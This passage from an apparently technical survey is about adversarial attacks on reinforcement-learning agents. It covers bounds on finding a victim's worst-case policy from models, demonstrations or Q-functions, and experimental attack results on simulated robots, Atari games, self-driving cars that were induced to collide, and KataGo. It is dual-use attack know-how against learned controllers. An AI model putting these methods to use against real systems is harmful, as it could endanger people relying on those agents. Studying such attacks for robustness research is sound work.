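|---|---|---|
| The full model | It can compute π⁻ exactly for discounted rewards or a fixed number of steps | Planning may be intractable if states are hidden |
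| A simulator | An ε-worst policy from polynomially many queries | The number of states may be too large |
| Episodes and deliberate exploration | An ε-worst policy from polynomially many episodes | Random exploration may need exponentially many |
| One run and a finite diameter | The victim's average reward approaches the minimum | With an infinite diameter, one step can rule out the worst outcome for ever |
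| Episodes with hidden states but informative observations | An ε-worst policy from polynomially many episodes | Computation may be intractable, and uninformative observations make the number of episodes exponential |
| Episodes without rewards | Data that can yield an ε-worst policy once a reward description arrives | Until then, the adversary can't tell the worst policy from the best |
| A large environment where every policy has a linear Q-function | Efficient learning with a simulator, or from episodes if transitions are deterministic | Linearity for π⁻ alone can leave an exponential cost, even with a simulator |
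| A general policy class in a Block MDP, a local simulator and well-spread resets | A policy close to the most harmful one in the class | Either kind of access alone is insufficient in general, and the class may not contain π⁻ |
| A deep network and a standard training algorithm | Nothing in general | Training may stop at a policy far above V⁻ |

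## What can expert knowledge replace?

An adversary that can't explore an environment well may already know something about it. Qiaoben and colleagues write that an adversary with some expert knowledge can specify a worst-case policy, but they don't say what kind, and some kinds of knowledge help much more than others.

| What the adversary has | What this can replace | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
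| A model of transitions and rewards | Interaction | The effect of errors in the model |
| Demonstrations of harmful behaviour | Exploration and the reward function | Whether something worse exists |
| Demonstrations of good behaviour | Part of the search for harmful states | What the untried actions do |
| The victim's policy | Trials of how the victim responds | Which actions do the most damage |
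| The victim's Q-function | The reward function, if the transitions are known | The effect of several departures in a row |
| Useful features | Visits to every single state | Which behaviour is harmful |

### A model with errors

With an exact model, the adversary can compute π⁻ without interacting with the environment, but an engineer's simulator is usually slightly wrong. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model gets each reward wrong by at most b, and that for each state and action it misplaces at most a fraction q of the next-state probability. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows how large an error these inaccuracies can cause in the value of a policy.

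Run the same policy in the true environment and in the model, starting from the same state. At each step, the two processes keep at least a fraction 1 − q of the probability they still share, so after t steps they share at least (1 − q)ᵗ. The rewards differ by at most b on the shared part and by at most 1 on the rest. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − b)(1 − q)ᵗ. Adding these differences up with discounting gives a bound on the error in the value:

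1/(1 − γ) − (1 − b)/(1 − γ(1 − q))

Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that no smaller bound is possible. The older bound, the simulation lemma, is b/(1 − γ) + γq/(1 − γ)². It adds an error of q at every step, even after the two processes' state distributions no longer overlap, so it is far too large when γ is close to 1.

Both bounds compare one policy in two environments. The adversary needs to compare two policies in the true environment, namely π⁻ and the policy π̂ that is worst in the model. If V̂ stands for values in the model, then

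V^π̂ − V⁻ = (V^π̂ − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V̂^{π⁻}) + (V̂^{π⁻} − V⁻)

The middle term is never positive, because π̂ has the lowest value in the model. The other two terms are each at most the error bound, so the value of π̂ exceeds V⁻ by at most twice that bound. With b = q = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, twice the bound is 1.83, where values run from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 100.5, which guarantees nothing because values only run from 0 to 100.

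Small errors can cause the adversary a loss nearly this large. Suppose it can put the victim in one of two rooms, each with a reward of 1 per step. The victim never leaves the first room. In the second, it has a 2% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward. The adversary's model puts this chance at 1% in both rooms, so they look equally harmful and the adversary may choose the first. At γ = 0.9, the victim's expected return is then 10 instead of 8.47. The loss of 1.53 is close to the doubled bound, which is 1.65 when only the transitions are wrong.

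A model can also be badly wrong and still give the right policy. In the two-state example, suppose the model wrongly gives "stay" a 50% chance of returning the victim to s0. The value of "go, stay" from s0 is then 1.38 in the model, when the true value is −7, but "go, stay" is still the worst policy in the model.

If the adversary learned its model from data, the source of the data also matters. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma whose bound has a second term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. A model fitted to the records of a well-trained agent is therefore least reliable for policies like π⁻.

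### Copying harmful demonstrations

Behaviour cloning imitates an expert by training a policy on recorded episodes to predict the expert's action in each state. The learner sees no rewards. If the expert does damage, the learned policy should do about as much.

The classical bound on how much reward the clone can lose depends on its error rate e, the fraction of the expert's steps at which the clone would choose differently. Over H steps, the chance that the clone departs from the expert at least once is at most He. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and R, departing can reduce it by at most R, so the clone's expected reward is within RHe of the expert's. With H = R = 20 and e = 1%, the gap is at most 4. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that a bound of this order is tight for an MDP with only three states.

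Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, improve the result for learners that choose the policy under which the recorded actions are most likely. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a class Π of candidate policies, then after n recorded episodes the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

The episode length now appears only through R and possibly Π. The proof directly bounds the chance that the clone departs at any point in an episode, instead of adding up a separate chance for each step as the classical argument does.

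Foster and colleagues stress that the expert can be any policy, not just an optimal one. Their bound limits how much less than the expert the clone may earn, whereas an adversary needs a limit on how much more it may earn. Cloning doesn't use rewards, so the bound also holds when the rewards' signs are flipped, which gives the adversary that limit.

On the earlier 10 by 10 grid with five moves and 20 steps, Π contains 5¹⁰⁰ policies if the expert ignores the time step. With R = 20 and δ = 0.05, about 132,000 demonstrations then guarantee a gap of at most 0.2. A worst-case policy may have to depend on the time step, and if it does, the number rises to about 2.6 million. For exploration, the leading term on the same task was 100 million episodes, without its constant. Halving the gap takes twice as many episodes with cloning and four times as many with exploration, but cloning loses this advantage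 in general if the expert randomises.

Features can further reduce the number of demonstrations the adversary needs. If the expert's action probabilities follow a softmax formula with d known features, the gap is of order Rd/n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. The adversary still needs the demonstrations because it can't tell from the features alone which behaviour is harmful.

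An adversary might be able to ask the expert what to do in situations that the clone itself gets into. Foster and colleagues prove that such questions can't improve the general rate when the same parameters determine the policy at every step, as in nearly all practical imitation learning. The questions can help if the policy has separate parameters for each step and no single departure from the expert's actions lowers the reward much.

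All these guarantees are relative to the demonstrator. If the demonstrated policy's value is 10 above V⁻, a perfect clone's value is too, and the adversary cannot detect the gap from the recordings.

### Making a victim follow the demonstrations

An adversary that can only disturb observations can't simply run the clone. For this case, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) designed the Behavior Imitation Attack mentioned earlier, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*. They train the adversary against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour under attack from the recordings. The adversary earns reward when the discriminator can't tell them apart.

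Yamabe and colleagues prove that, for many common measures of the difference between two behaviours, the best imitation attack is an optimal policy in an MDP that has the transitions of the attacker's MDP and a reward from the discriminator. The adversary therefore doesn't need the victim's network. In one version, the adversary doesn't need to see the victim's actions either, because the discriminator compares only successive states.

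The attack was tested on simulated robot arms from the Meta-World benchmark. Each victim had learned one task, such as opening a window, and the adversary tried to make it do the opposite. The adversary had 20 episodes of demonstrations. The table gives average rewards for the adversary's task, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Task the adversary wants | Demonstrator | Attack from demonstrations | Attack trained on the task's reward | State-by-state imitation |
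|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | 4543 | 3962 | 4505 | 1666 |
| Pull the handle | 4442 | 4268 | 3617 | 2198 |
| Open the faucet | 4544 | 3031 | 1448 | 2541 |
| Open the window | 4508 | 566 | 506 | 515 |

The results vary widely between episodes, and the 3031 result has a standard deviation of nearly 1,500. Still, the demonstrations were about as useful as the reward function. State-by-state imitation searches for the false observation that brings the victim's next action closest to the demonstrator's. It did worse than the attack from demonstrations on all ten tasks, even though it had access to the victim's network. This fits the earlier argument that an adversary should plan for what it can make the victim do later. No method could make a victim open the window if it had been trained to close it. Yamabe and colleagues suggest this is because the two behaviours are too different.

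Four episodes of demonstrations, far fewer than the cloning bound requires, worked almost as well as 20. This method isn't comparable to cloning, though, because the adversary also practises on the victim in the environment. The demonstrations replace the reward function but not the interaction. They also came from a policy that had already trained on the target task with its true reward. An adversary could use demonstrations of π⁻ in this way only if someone had already found π⁻.

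An expert who can't perform the harmful behaviour may still recognise it. The preference-based attack in *RAT*, for example, used 9,000 preference labels in its robot-arm tasks. To target π⁻, the expert would have to judge which behaviour gives the victim less total reward.

### Why good demonstrations are not enough

Recordings of competent behaviour are much easier to find than recordings of sabotage. Suppose an adversary has unlimited recordings of an expert who follows "go, back", the best policy in the two-state example. The recordings never include "stay", so they would be identical in a second environment where "stay" does the same as "back".

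In the original environment, the worst-case policy is "go, stay", with a value of −7 from s0. In the second, the worst-case policy is to choose "safe" forever, with a value of 10, and "go, stay" is one of the best policies. The adversary can't learn which environment it is in from more recordings.

The adversary could gamble on "go, stay", which would leave it only 0.53 worse off if it were in the second environment. But suppose s1 has 100 actions that the expert never takes, and one is the trap while the other 99 work like "back". The adversary then has a 1% chance of picking the trap, and if it misses, the victim gets the best possible return.

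### Coverage

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure how well a dataset suits a particular policy. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the data that record this pair. The coverage coefficient is

C^π = max over s and a of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a)

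C is 1 if the data match the policy's own behaviour, and infinite if the policy ever does something that the data don't contain. For the adversary, C is therefore 1 with demonstrations of π⁻, and usually infinite with perfect demonstrations of good behaviour.

Real experts make mistakes, which are useful to an adversary. Suppose the expert in the two-state example presses "stay" by accident on 1% of its visits to s1. About 0.5% of a long recording then shows "stay", while π⁻ spends 90% of its discounted time on it, so C is about 179 for the worst-case policy and about 1.06 for the best policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the gap to the best policy after N recorded steps by a term of the order of √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵N)), and with flipped rewards the bound applies to π⁻. By this formula, the adversary needs about 170 times as many recorded steps as someone looking for the best policy in recordings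 of the same expert. A better algorithm might reduce the factor, but their lower bound also grows with C, so in the hardest environments any method needs more data when coverage is poor.

### Caution when the adversary can't experiment

Picking the action that looks most harmful in a fixed dataset is risky. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this for a learner that wants high reward, and their example can be reversed for an adversary. Suppose the worst action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of nine others gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The data contain 400 trials of the worst action and one trial of another action, which happened to give 0. An adversary that trusts the averages chooses that other action, whose true average reward is 0.75. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that such errors can lose the reward-seeking learner nearly 0.3 in reward on average, even if more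 than 90% of the data concern the right action.

Their remedy is to be pessimistic about whatever the data cover poorly, which for an adversary means assuming that unfamiliar actions give the victim high rewards. The adversary adds an allowance of √(ln(2A/δ)/(2n)) to the average reward of an action with n trials, where A is the number of actions, and then picks the action with the lowest total. With δ = 0.05, the worst action scores 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59 and the action with one trial scores 0 + 1.73, so the adversary chooses correctly. An action without any data gets the highest possible reward, 1, plus an allowance of 1.

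This is the opposite of the rule for exploration, because an adversary with a fixed dataset can't test its assumption by trying an action.

Neither caution nor hope about untried actions helps an adversary that has only perfect demonstrations of "go, back". A cautious adversary avoids "safe" and "stay" because it has no data on them, so it copies the expert and learns the best policy. A hopeful one assumes that both actions are worth −10, the lowest value possible. In s0 it estimates "go" at 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7, so it prefers "safe", which it values at −10 but which actually gives the victim 10. The same assumption led the exploring adversary to π⁻ in six steps because each step corrected an estimate.

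Caution still gives the adversary a useful guarantee when the data don't cover π⁻. For single decisions, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that their method does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, and they note that their results extend to arbitrary comparison policies. So the adversary can find a policy nearly as harmful as the worst one that its data cover well.

### The victim's policy does not reveal the worst one

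An adversary that can only watch the victim may be able to approximate the victim's policy. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trains a model to imitate the victim in two-player games and uses the model's predictions to help train the adversary.

An adversary can predict what the victim will do without knowing what would hurt it. Suppose the victim faces a single decision between three actions and always takes the first. This policy is optimal whether the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, which makes the third action the worst, or 1, −1 and 0, which makes the second the worst.

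Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, has this ambiguity too. If a deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function, it stays optimal when we subtract a million from the reward for an action it never takes in some state, because its own value stays the same and no other policy's value rises. But if the agent can reach that state with any reasonable probability, the worst-case policy now goes there to take that action. Even a perfect record of optimal behaviour is therefore consistent with almost any untaken action being the disastrous one.

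A victim that randomises in a particular way gives away much more. Some training methods reward an agent for randomness by adding τ times the entropy of its policy at each step. If the victim is exactly optimal for this combined objective, its policy satisfies

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a | s) + W(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) W(s′)

where W(s) is the optimal value of s including the bonus. The adversary doesn't know W. But when it adds up the discounted rewards of a run, each W term after the first cancels on average against one from the step before. The expected return of any other policy is therefore W at the start plus τ times the expected discounted sum of ln π(a | s) over the actions it takes. W at the start is the same for all policies, so π⁻ is the policy with the lowest such sum. Roughly speaking, it takes the actions that the victim finds least likely, while planning ahead to states where those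 actions are very unlikely.

In the two-state example with τ = 1, such a victim chooses "go" in s0 about 42% of the time and "stay" in s1 about 9% of the time. From s0, the discounted sum of log probabilities is −22.5 for "go" followed by "stay" forever, and −5.5 for "safe" forever. These sums differ by 17, as do the true values of the two policies, −7 and 10.

The worst policy is identifiable here, but only if the adversary knows the transitions and the victim fits the formula. The calculation also depends heavily on the victim's least frequent actions, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate by watching the victim.

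### A Q-value covers one departure

The victim's Q-function contains more information than its policy, because it also ranks the actions that the victim doesn't take. However, each Q-value gives the expected return after at most one departure from the victim's policy, whereas a worst-case policy may depart from it at every step.

Suppose there is one state and γ = 0.9. The victim works, which gives a reward of 1 per step and keeps it in the same state, so its value is 10. Pressing a red button gives a reward of −1 and also keeps the victim in that state. Pressing a blue button gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. Both buttons have a Q-value of 8, since −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, but pressing red forever gives a total discounted reward of −10, while pressing blue gives 8. If the buttons swapped their effects, the Q-function would stay the same but the worst-case policy would change.

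An adversary that also knows the transitions can resolve this, because it can subtract the future from each Q-value to get the reward:

r(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

The adversary can then compute π⁻ by planning, but errors in the Q-function grow in the process. If each Q-value is off by at most 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the rewards derived from them can be off by 0.19, and the resulting policy's value can be up to 3.8 above V⁻. A trained network's errors may be much larger for actions that the victim rarely tried in training, and π⁻ is likely to need some of those actions.

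### Combining expert data with interaction

A little interaction can fill gaps that no amount of expert data would fill. In the lock with 20 presses, a harmful demonstration that stops after 15 leaves five presses to find. Random play from that point finds them in 32 episodes on average, compared with about a million from the start.

Demonstrations of good policies can help in the same way. Suppose the first 19 presses lead to a final choice where one button gives the victim 1 and the other gives it −1. A demonstration of the best policy then shows the adversary all but the last press of the worst-case policy, and the adversary needs only one episode to test the other button. But if the two policies diverge at the first press, the demonstration is almost useless.

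*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) combines expert data with interaction to attack simulated self-driving cars. The adversary can falsify the car's observations only a few times per episode. At each step, it decides whether to attack and which acceleration to induce. A search using the car's network then finds a suitable false observation. The adversary earns reward only when one of its attacks causes a collision. Such rewards are rare early in training, which makes learning from scratch unreliable.

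The "experts" in this study are adversaries trained with a previous method. Fan and colleagues keep only the experts' successful episodes, from several traffic scenarios, and remove many of the steps without an attack so that these don't dominate the data. They then clone the experts' behaviour from 250,000 samples, using an ensemble of five networks that each combine three specialised subnetworks.

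The new adversary trains for 512,000 steps with PPO and is penalized by β times the KL divergence between its policy and the clone's. A fixed β would limit what it can learn from a bad expert. For example, suppose one of two actions does 1 unit of damage and the other does none, and the expert takes the harmful one 10% of the time. With β = 1, the adversary's best policy under the penalty is to take the harmful action 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, that rises to more than 99.9%. If the expert never takes the harmful action, the penalty for taking it is infinite for any positive β.

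Fan and colleagues therefore lower β as the adversary's average return approaches the highest possible return. An adversary doesn't normally know this maximum, so it has to estimate it. If it wrongly assumes that it can cause a collision in every episode, β never reaches zero and the expert keeps some influence.

They tested the method on left turns at a junction without traffic lights and on merging from a slip road, with at most four attacks per episode. The victims had trained with PPO, SAC or TD3, all standard algorithms. The table gives collision rates averaged over five training runs.

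| Victim and task | No expert | Expert with a fixed penalty | Expert with adaptive β |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3% | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2% | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| PPO, merging | 82.5% | 76.2% | 82.5% |
| SAC, merging | 69.8% | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| TD3, merging | 65.5% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

Averaged over the six cases, the adaptive method raised the collision rate from 64% to 72%, but about four fifths of this gain came from one case, the TD3 car turning left. In that case, the standard deviation between training runs was 23 percentage points without an expert and below 1 point with the adaptive method, so the expert seems to have prevented some runs from failing.

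The benefit also depends on how good the expert is. Against the PPO victim, the cloned expert alone caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges. Guidance helped the adaptive method in all three left-turn cases. In merging, it made almost no difference against two victims and weakened the attack against the third. The fixed penalty lowered the collision rate in all three merging cases, so reducing β limited the harm from a bad expert in two of them.

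None of these adversaries tried to find π⁻. The car's own reward at each step is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if it collides, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps. A car that drives at full speed for ten steps and then crashes earns about 9, while a car that never moves earns 0. Making the car stand still would therefore have been the stronger attack, as measured by the car's own reward.

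## What have trained adversaries achieved in experiments?

In most experiments, researchers train a victim, freeze it, train an adversary against it, and compare the victim's average reward per episode with and without interference. The result depends on the victim, the perturbation radius κ, what the adversary knows, and how many adversaries the researchers trained before reporting the best one.

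### Simulated robots

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tested adversaries on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The victims, trained with PPO, control simulated bodies and earn reward mainly by moving forward. At every step, a victim receives 11 measurements in Hopper, 17 in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 in Ant. The adversary may change each measurement by at most κ. It is a direct learner, meaning that its network outputs the whole disturbance, and it treats the victim as a black box.

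The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, learns a value function for the victim and uses it to steer the victim towards low-value actions.

| Task | κ | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Direct learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
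| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |

The direct learner lowered the victim's score more than Robust Sarsa did on all four tasks, but Robust Sarsa, the older attack, already achieved most of the drop in Hopper and Walker2d. In HalfCheetah and Ant the score became negative, meaning that the victim moved away from its goal, as described at the start.

To get these results, the researchers trained between 100 and 200 adversaries with different settings for each victim and reported the one that left the victim with the lowest reward. In *ATLA robust RL*, the code page for the same work, Zhang, Chen and colleagues provide a script that tries 216 settings for Ant, and they warn that the attack is sensitive to them. The Ant victim trained for 10 million steps. If each of the 216 adversaries trained for as long, the search would take over 2 billion steps. Robust Sarsa takes much less computation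 because its value function trains in a few minutes, although the researchers tried 30 versions of that too.

The paper puts the word "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the optimal attack. The researchers attacked 28 victims, produced by seven training methods on each of the four tasks. The direct learner did the most damage to 23 of them, and Robust Sarsa did more damage to the other five. An optimal attack would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same radius, so the direct learner's attacks on those five weren't optimal. One of the five was a Walker2d victim with a recurrent network, which can remember past observations. It kept a reward of 1,523 under the direct learner and 1,259 under Robust Sarsa.

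Two of the five exceptions are easy to miss. The code page lists rewards of 3,663 and 5,058 for the most robust Walker2d and HalfCheetah agents under the "strongest attack". The paper reports lower rewards for the same agents under Robust Sarsa, 3,239 and 4,806.

Some disturbances helped the victim. An Ant agent trained to react smoothly to small changes in its observations earned 4,292 without interference and 4,986 with random noise. With standard deviations around 400 over 50 episodes, the difference is unlikely to be luck. A single false observation also raised the victim's return in the two-state example, so an adversary has to find out which disturbances hurt.

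### Learning from pixels

The direct learner did badly when observations were images. Sun and colleagues compared it with PA-AD, their director-and-actor method, on Atari games. Each adversary trained for 5 million frames against victims trained with DQN, which pick the action with the highest estimated Q-value, and for 10 million frames against victims trained with A2C, which randomise their actions. The victims themselves had trained for 6 million and 10 million frames respectively. The table shows six of the 13 combinations of game and victim, with scores averaged over 1,000 episodes.

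| Game and victim | κ | No attack | Random noise | Direct learner | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Tutankham, DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 202 | 0 |
| Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 4 |
| Alien, A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,661 | 507 |

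In all 13 cases, the direct learner, whose ideal solution is an optimal attack, did about as much damage as random noise. It also did less damage every time than a simple attack that needs no training, doesn't plan ahead, and only makes the victim's preferred action less likely. On Pong with the DQN victim, the simple attack brought the score down to −10.

The director in PA-AD has far fewer options to choose from, and it learned within the same budget. PA-AD produced the lowest average victim score in all 13 cases, though for the DQN victim on Seaquest its average of 2,304 was statistically indistinguishable from a heuristic attack's 2,337. It drove the DQN victims in Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham to the lowest possible score, so no adversary could have done better. In a separate test of one of PA-AD's parameters, however, the average Pong score stayed above that minimum, between −18 and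 −20, for every value tested, including the default.

The comparison supports a claim about efficiency, but a direct learner might still succeed from pixels with longer training. Sun and colleagues also describe a single learning rate for each type of Atari victim, whereas the 2021 successes in MuJoCo came from a search over many settings.

The radii in these experiments are tiny. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The radius is smaller than that in 12 of the 13 cases, and in Pong it is a twentieth of a grey level. In those 12 cases, an adversary couldn't make the permitted change by editing an ordinary image file. It would have to alter the pixel values after the software has converted them to decimals.

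### "Optimal" attacks that later attacks beat

Sun and colleagues also ran PA-AD on the four MuJoCo tasks, using the same radii as the 2021 study. They attacked ordinary victims and three kinds of agent trained for robustness. The first kind was penalized for reacting strongly to small changes in its observations, the second trained against direct learners with a similar penalty, and the third trained against PA-AD adversaries. Each cell gives the victim's reward under the direct learner, then under PA-AD.

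| Task | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty | Trained against direct learners | Trained against PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 / 160 | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 / 804 | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 / −356 | 3,028 / 2,512 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | −872 / −2,580 | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

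The Ant agent that had trained against direct learners is the most striking case. It earned 5,359 without interference and 3,765 under the attack that the 2021 study called "optimal", so it looked fairly safe. PA-AD reduced its reward to 220 with the same radius. The agent's worst-case reward was therefore at least 3,500 points lower than its reward under the earlier attack.

PA-AD did more damage in 14 of the 16 cases. For the first three types of victim, the direct learner's scores match those published in 2021, so they come from searches over 100 to 200 adversaries, while each PA-AD score is the best of 50. But PA-AD had the advantage of access to the victim's network, so an attacker without that access can't simply switch to it.

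The largest gains were on Ant, which fits the argument for a smaller action space. A direct learner has to choose 111 numbers at each step there, while the director only proposes a target for the robot's eight motors. PA-AD also starts with an advantage because, even with an untrained director, the actor pushes the victim well away from its usual behaviour, whereas an untrained direct learner adds something like random noise. In learning curves averaged over ten runs on Ant, PA-AD did more damage from the beginning and converged faster.

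The two exceptions show that PA-AD isn't optimal in practice either. Against the ordinary HalfCheetah victim, the direct learner lowered the score to −660, while PA-AD lowered it only to −356. The Hopper agent trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the direct learner. It had probably learned to resist the kind of disturbance PA-AD produces, so testing it with PA-AD alone would have made it look about 1,000 points safer than it was. Sun and colleagues state that PA-AD is the strongest attack on the robust models, but their own result for this agent contradicts that.

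### The two-stage attack

Qiaoben and colleagues' attack trains a worst-case policy and makes the victim imitate it. They tested the attack on ordinary MuJoCo victims released with the 2021 study and ran the direct learner for comparison.

| Task | κ | No attack | Direct learner | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 880 | −30 |
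| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | −658 | −315 |

The two-stage attack won on three tasks and lost on HalfCheetah, where the direct learner also beat PA-AD. The results for Hopper and Walker2d can't be compared with those in the other two papers because the radii differ. In Walker2d, the radius κ is three times as large here. Yet random noise did less damage at this larger radius (the victim scored 4,275 instead of 3,007), so the radius may not be the only difference between the experiments.

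For Ant and HalfCheetah, all three papers use a radius of 0.15 and apparently the same victims. The direct learner's HalfCheetah score is nearly identical in all of them, but its Ant score is −872 in the 2021 study and −493 in the paper by Qiaoben and colleagues, who don't explain the difference. The two-stage attack's Ant score of −841 beats only the second figure, so its win there depends on a weaker run of the direct learner. PA-AD's Ant score is far lower, at −2,580.

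### What the scores imply about V⁻

A victim under attack is following some policy, so its average reward can't be below the lowest average reward that any policy earns on that task. Each score, whatever its radius, is therefore an upper limit on V⁻, measured here as undiscounted reward per episode and subject to sampling error. If the papers used the same versions of the tasks, V⁻ is at most about −2,580 for Ant, −886 for HalfCheetah, −30 for Walker2d and 112 for Hopper. The HalfCheetah figure comes from a victim with a recurrent network in the 2021 study.

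On Ant, the two-stage attack thus ended at least 1,700 points above V⁻. The radius doesn't explain this gap, because PA-AD reached −2,580 with the same radius and apparently the same victim. The trained "worst-case" policy may have been far from the worst, or the victim may not have followed it in the states that mattered. Knowing the reward that the trained policy earns on its own would help to separate these explanations. In either case, Qiaoben and colleagues trained on the flipped reward in this environment and still didn't find the most harmful behaviour that the victim could be made to show.

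### The two-stage attack on Atari

Qiaoben and colleagues compared their Atari attack only with methods that compute each disturbance separately, arguing that direct learners are inefficient on Atari. They limited the total size of the disturbance across the image rather than the change to each pixel, so their limits aren't comparable with those of Sun and colleagues. Each score is an average over five episodes.

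| Game | DQN victim, before / after | A2C victim, before / after | PPO victim, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 / 14 | 13,564 / 47 | 16,999 / 127 |
| Pong | 20.5 / −21 | 21 / −21 | 20.6 / −21 |
| SpaceInvaders | 509 / 0 | 634 / 27 | 952 / 166 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 / 7 | 15,222 / 188 | 1,873 / 365 |

Each score after the attack is the lower of two results, one from a single large step away from the true image and one from ten smaller steps. The DQN victims' scores are close to the lowest possible. The PPO victims kept more of their scores, but the radii vary between victims, so this doesn't show that PPO produces sturdier agents. The Pong results are little help in judging which attack is best, because at least one attack without a worst-case policy also reached −21 against both the DQN and the A2C victim.

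A ten-step search should bring the victim's response closer to the target policy than a single step does, and it usually did more damage. In Qbert, however, the A2C victim scored 301 points after the ten-step search and only 47 after the single step, while the PPO victim scored 271 and 127. This may be because a closer imitation isn't always more harmful, as the earlier counterexamples show, or because the search failed to improve the imitation.

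### How much training did the worst-case policies need?

Qiaoben and colleagues trained each of their deceptive policies for 1 million steps on Atari, compared with 10 million steps for the DQN and PPO victims and 40 million for the A2C victims. An adversary can also reuse a policy against other victims in the same game, so it doesn't have to train a new one for each. Some of these games may also take little skill to play badly. In Pong, for example, a player that never moves its bat will lose heavily.

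For MuJoCo, the paper reports training for "1,000 steps", which is very unlikely to mean 1,000 interactions with the environment. An episode in these tasks normally lasts up to 1,000 interactions, so the policy would have trained for about one full episode. PPO, the training algorithm, collects a batch of experience before each network update. The 2017 paper that introduced PPO used batches of 2,048 interactions in its MuJoCo experiments, and with batches of that size, training would have stopped before the first update.

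The number makes sense if a "step" is one update. A thousand updates of 2,048 interactions each come to about 2.05 million interactions. According to the 2021 study, the victims for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah trained for 2 million, and Qiaoben and colleagues trained the deceptive policies with the same settings as the victims. The paper doesn't define the unit, so this is an inference.

If it is right, the deceptive policies for these three tasks took as much training as the victims, as one would expect if learning the worst policy is about as hard as learning the best. The paper's statement that deceptive policies needed significantly fewer steps would then hold only for Ant, whose victim trained for 10 million interactions. Training five deceptive policies for one of the three tasks would take about 10 million interactions in total, still much less than the 200 million needed for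 a search over 100 direct learners trained for 2 million each.

### Adversaries as opponents in games

An adversary can also attack by playing against the victim, without falsifying anything. If the victim's policy is fixed, the adversary again faces its own MDP, provided it can observe everything the victim's moves depend on.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained adversaries for games between simulated robots. The adversaries could play any number of games against their victims but couldn't see the victims' networks. They beat most of the victims after training for less than 3% as many steps as the victims had. In one game, the victim has to run past a blocker. The adversary, playing the blocker, learned to collapse on the ground in a way that made the victim fall over, without touching it or standing up. The victim did much better when the researchers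 hid the adversary's position from it, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the victim observed. The attack was less successful in games where the victim observed only a few numbers about its opponent.

Go is a harder test because the best programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, one of the strongest programs. Their adversary searches possible continuations and uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it needed more access than the adversaries in the robot games. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

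The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a strength well above human level. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, KataGo's expected reward was below 0.03, and the minimum possible is 0. Because this minimum is known, the result shows directly that the attack is nearly optimal, which the MuJoCo scores can't show.

The adversary isn't good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into a circular formation of stones that KataGo wrongly considers safe. Humans have learned the same trick. An earlier version of the adversary got KataGo to end the game too soon and lose under the scoring rules used for computer play. Some Go players objected that KataGo would have won under the usual human rules. The later attack doesn't depend on this difference in rules.

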